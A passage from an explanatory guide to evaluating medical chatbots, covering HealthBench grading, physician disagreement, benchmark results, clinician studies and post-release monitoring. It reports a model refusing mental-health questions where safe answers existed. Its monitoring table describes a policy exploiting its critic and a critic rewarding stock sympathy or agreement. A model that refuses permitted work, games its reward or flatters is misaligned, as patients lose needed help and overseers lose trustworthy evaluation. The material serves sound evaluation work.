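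GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets each criterion. OpenAI checked it against physicians' decisions, and Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for criteria that a reply met and criteria that it didn't. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 against each other. This is reassuring about the grader, but physicians often disagreed with each other. Their decisions covered only 34 criteria that recur across conversations, so they are weak evidence of how well GPT-4.1 grades the thousands of criteria that each apply to a single case.

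Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined 60,896 of these decisions. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases overall, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals and 30% of those about asking for missing context. Missing or ambiguous information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. A team writing its own test can therefore get more consistent marks by including the details clinicians need, such as the patient's other medicines, except where it is testing whether the model asks for them.

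### Where current models stand

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations that concern mental health. The top five, which included Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, scored between 0.61 and 0.63 and were statistically tied. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.18. Newer models didn't always score higher than older ones. Kimi K3 scored 0.57, while its predecessor, K2.6, scored 0.63. This is a good reason to repeat the acceptance test for every release, even when general benchmarks improve.

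Claude Opus 5 also refused to respond in 10 of the 610 conversations, many of them about psychiatric medication. Flathers and colleagues scored these refusals as written, usually near zero. An acceptance test should do the same when a safe answer exists.

Products that patients already use can do much worse than the leading models. Agnoli and colleagues sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026 and graded the AI-written summaries that appear above the search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where a rubric named an inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries contained it. A summary's accuracy was unrelated to how well its citations supported it, so checking citations can't replace grading the medical content.

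A model with a high average score can also give occasional very bad replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the worst-case scores of the leading models of the time were about a third lower than their averages, and that these models handled emergencies unreliably. HealthBench also doesn't measure whether a patient understood the reply or acted on it. Because the benchmark is public, a model may have seen its questions in training. A team that has used HealthBench's criteria as rewards can't treat the score as independent evidence.

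### Newer benchmarks

Several successors fill some of these gaps. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) describes three. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations based on real chats with clinicians. LiveMedBench has 2,756 cases and is designed to exclude questions that models have already seen. MentalHealthBench has 1,215 conversations in 11 languages, and 39% of its criteria are penalties. A fourth successor, ClinConsensus, has 2,500 cases from Chinese clinical practice with 30 criteria each, and gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of them.

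*PatientAgentBench* (2026) is closer to how patients use a chatbot, because each of its 1,200 scenarios can run up to 15 turns. The ten models tested differed most in triage (judging how urgently someone needs care). Depending on the model, triage was adequate in 32% to 88% of conversations, although two language models did the scoring.

Dixit and Hosseini also tested whether the wording of criteria affects scores. Some criteria award full points for meeting "at least one of" several requirements, while others require all of them. When the researchers split these criteria into separate items and regraded the same replies, the scores of six models on HealthBench Professional fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, but their ranking didn't change. When criteria are imperfect, comparing a new model with an old one can therefore be more reliable than using a fixed pass mark.

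### Recent evaluations by clinicians

Clinicians have also rated chatbots' replies directly. In *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling* (2026), Hu, Lai and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 42 questions in May 2026. One orthopaedic nursing expert and two senior orthopaedic trauma physicians, each with more than 20 years' experience, rated the 210 replies.

 

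The raters judged 199 of the replies (94.8%) safe. Average accuracy ranged from 4.31 to 4.50 out of 5, with no detectable difference between the chatbots. Empathy ranged from 4.17 for Microsoft Copilot to 4.50 for Gemini, a small but statistically significant difference.

All 11 unsafe replies came from three questions. When asked about getting in and out of bed, all five chatbots gave general "good leg first" advice without enough warning about supervision or how much weight the leg could bear. Because chatbots can fail on the same questions, 210 replies to 42 questions provide much less evidence than 210 replies to different questions. ChatGPT's 39 safe replies out of 42 are compatible with a true safe-reply rate of about 81% to 98%.

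Hu and colleagues found no detectable difference in accuracy between the chatbots, but they warn that this doesn't show the chatbots were equally accurate. They also told every chatbot to give safe advice and explain warning signs, instructions that most patients wouldn't include. They removed the chatbots' names, but raters could still have recognized the chatbots by their layout and style, which might have influenced the empathy ratings. A team comparing two models should therefore give all replies the same formatting.

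In *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots 50 questions about diabetic eye disease without adding instructions. Five physicians with ophthalmology backgrounds judged 86% to 94% of the replies safe, depending on the chatbot, though their agreement on safety was only moderate (kappa 0.58). The safety rates may be lower because of the missing instructions, but the topic, raters and some of the models also differed.

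Copilot had the highest empathy score in the eye study and the lowest average in the hip study, so neither ranking is a good guide to how a chatbot will treat patients with another condition. Both studies used single questions, put each question to each chatbot only once, and had no patients among the raters. They can reveal unsafe advice and differences in tone, but not whether a patient would understand the reply. In the hip study, only two of the 210 replies met the sixth-grade reading level often recommended for patients.

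### What patients understand and do

In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to explain hospital discharge notes to a simulated patient. The model's reward depended on how well the patient then answered questions about the note. They also ran a trial with 13 students, who each took a test after a 15-minute text conversation. The four taught by the chatbot averaged 72%, compared with 75% for the four taught by an expert and 65% for the five taught by non-experts. With such small groups, these differences could easily be due to chance.

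As an acceptance test, a team could randomly assign lay readers to the old or new model's reply about warfarin, take the reply away, and ask which painkillers to avoid and when to seek emergency help. If readers of the kinder reply remembered these warnings less often, the added sympathy might be distracting them.

Measuring adherence or health takes a longer trial with real patients. Researchers could randomly assign patients to one of two models, then record whether they took a harmful combination of medicines or delayed urgent care. The AMIE trial described earlier had no such comparison. Hu and colleagues point out that an empathetic tone might make a chatbot seem more authoritative, so the trial should also check whether patients follow its wrong advice more often.

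### Monitoring after release

Faulty test software can also produce wrong results. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and corrected the HealthBench scores on 22 September because of a misconfiguration. To guard against such errors, Flathers and colleagues first ran their software on GPT-4.1. It scored 0.157 on HealthBench's hard subset, close to the published 0.16.

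After release, the team needs two samples of real conversations, both collected with patients' consent and stripped of identifying details. Clinicians mark a random sample to estimate how often errors occur. The second sample concentrates on difficult cases and helps the team compare versions of the model. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from difficult real conversations, and warns that error rates on those tests don't represent ordinary use.

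A rise in rare errors takes time to detect. Suppose clinicians mark 200 random replies a week and 1% normally contain a dangerous error. They will find two a week on average, but four or more in about one week in seven by chance alone. Over four weeks they would expect eight. An alarm set at 14 errors in four weeks would go off 3% of the time if the error rate had not changed and 73% of the time if it had doubled. A single severe error still needs immediate review.

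Some patterns suggest that the critic needs retraining:

| Sign | Likely problem | New labels to collect |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's scores rise from one release to the next, but clinicians' marks don't | The policy is exploiting the critic | Clinicians' marks on the highest-scoring replies |
| The critic gives high scores to outdated advice | A guideline or drug warning has changed | Correct and outdated replies on that subject |
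| The same sympathetic phrases appear in more and more replies | The critic rewards stock sympathy | Specific and generic replies to the same patients |
| Errors are most common when patients are distressed or mistaken | The critic rewards comfort or agreement | Kind corrections paired with kind but false replies |
| The critic agrees less with raters about a new group of patients | Their messages are out-of-distribution | Ratings from clinicians and patients familiar with that group |

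Retraining the critic doesn't change the model that patients are using. If that model is giving dangerous advice, the team should first restrict it or restore the previous version, then retrain the critic and the policy. The team then has to repeat the acceptance test on the new policy, replacing any questions it used for retraining with new ones.
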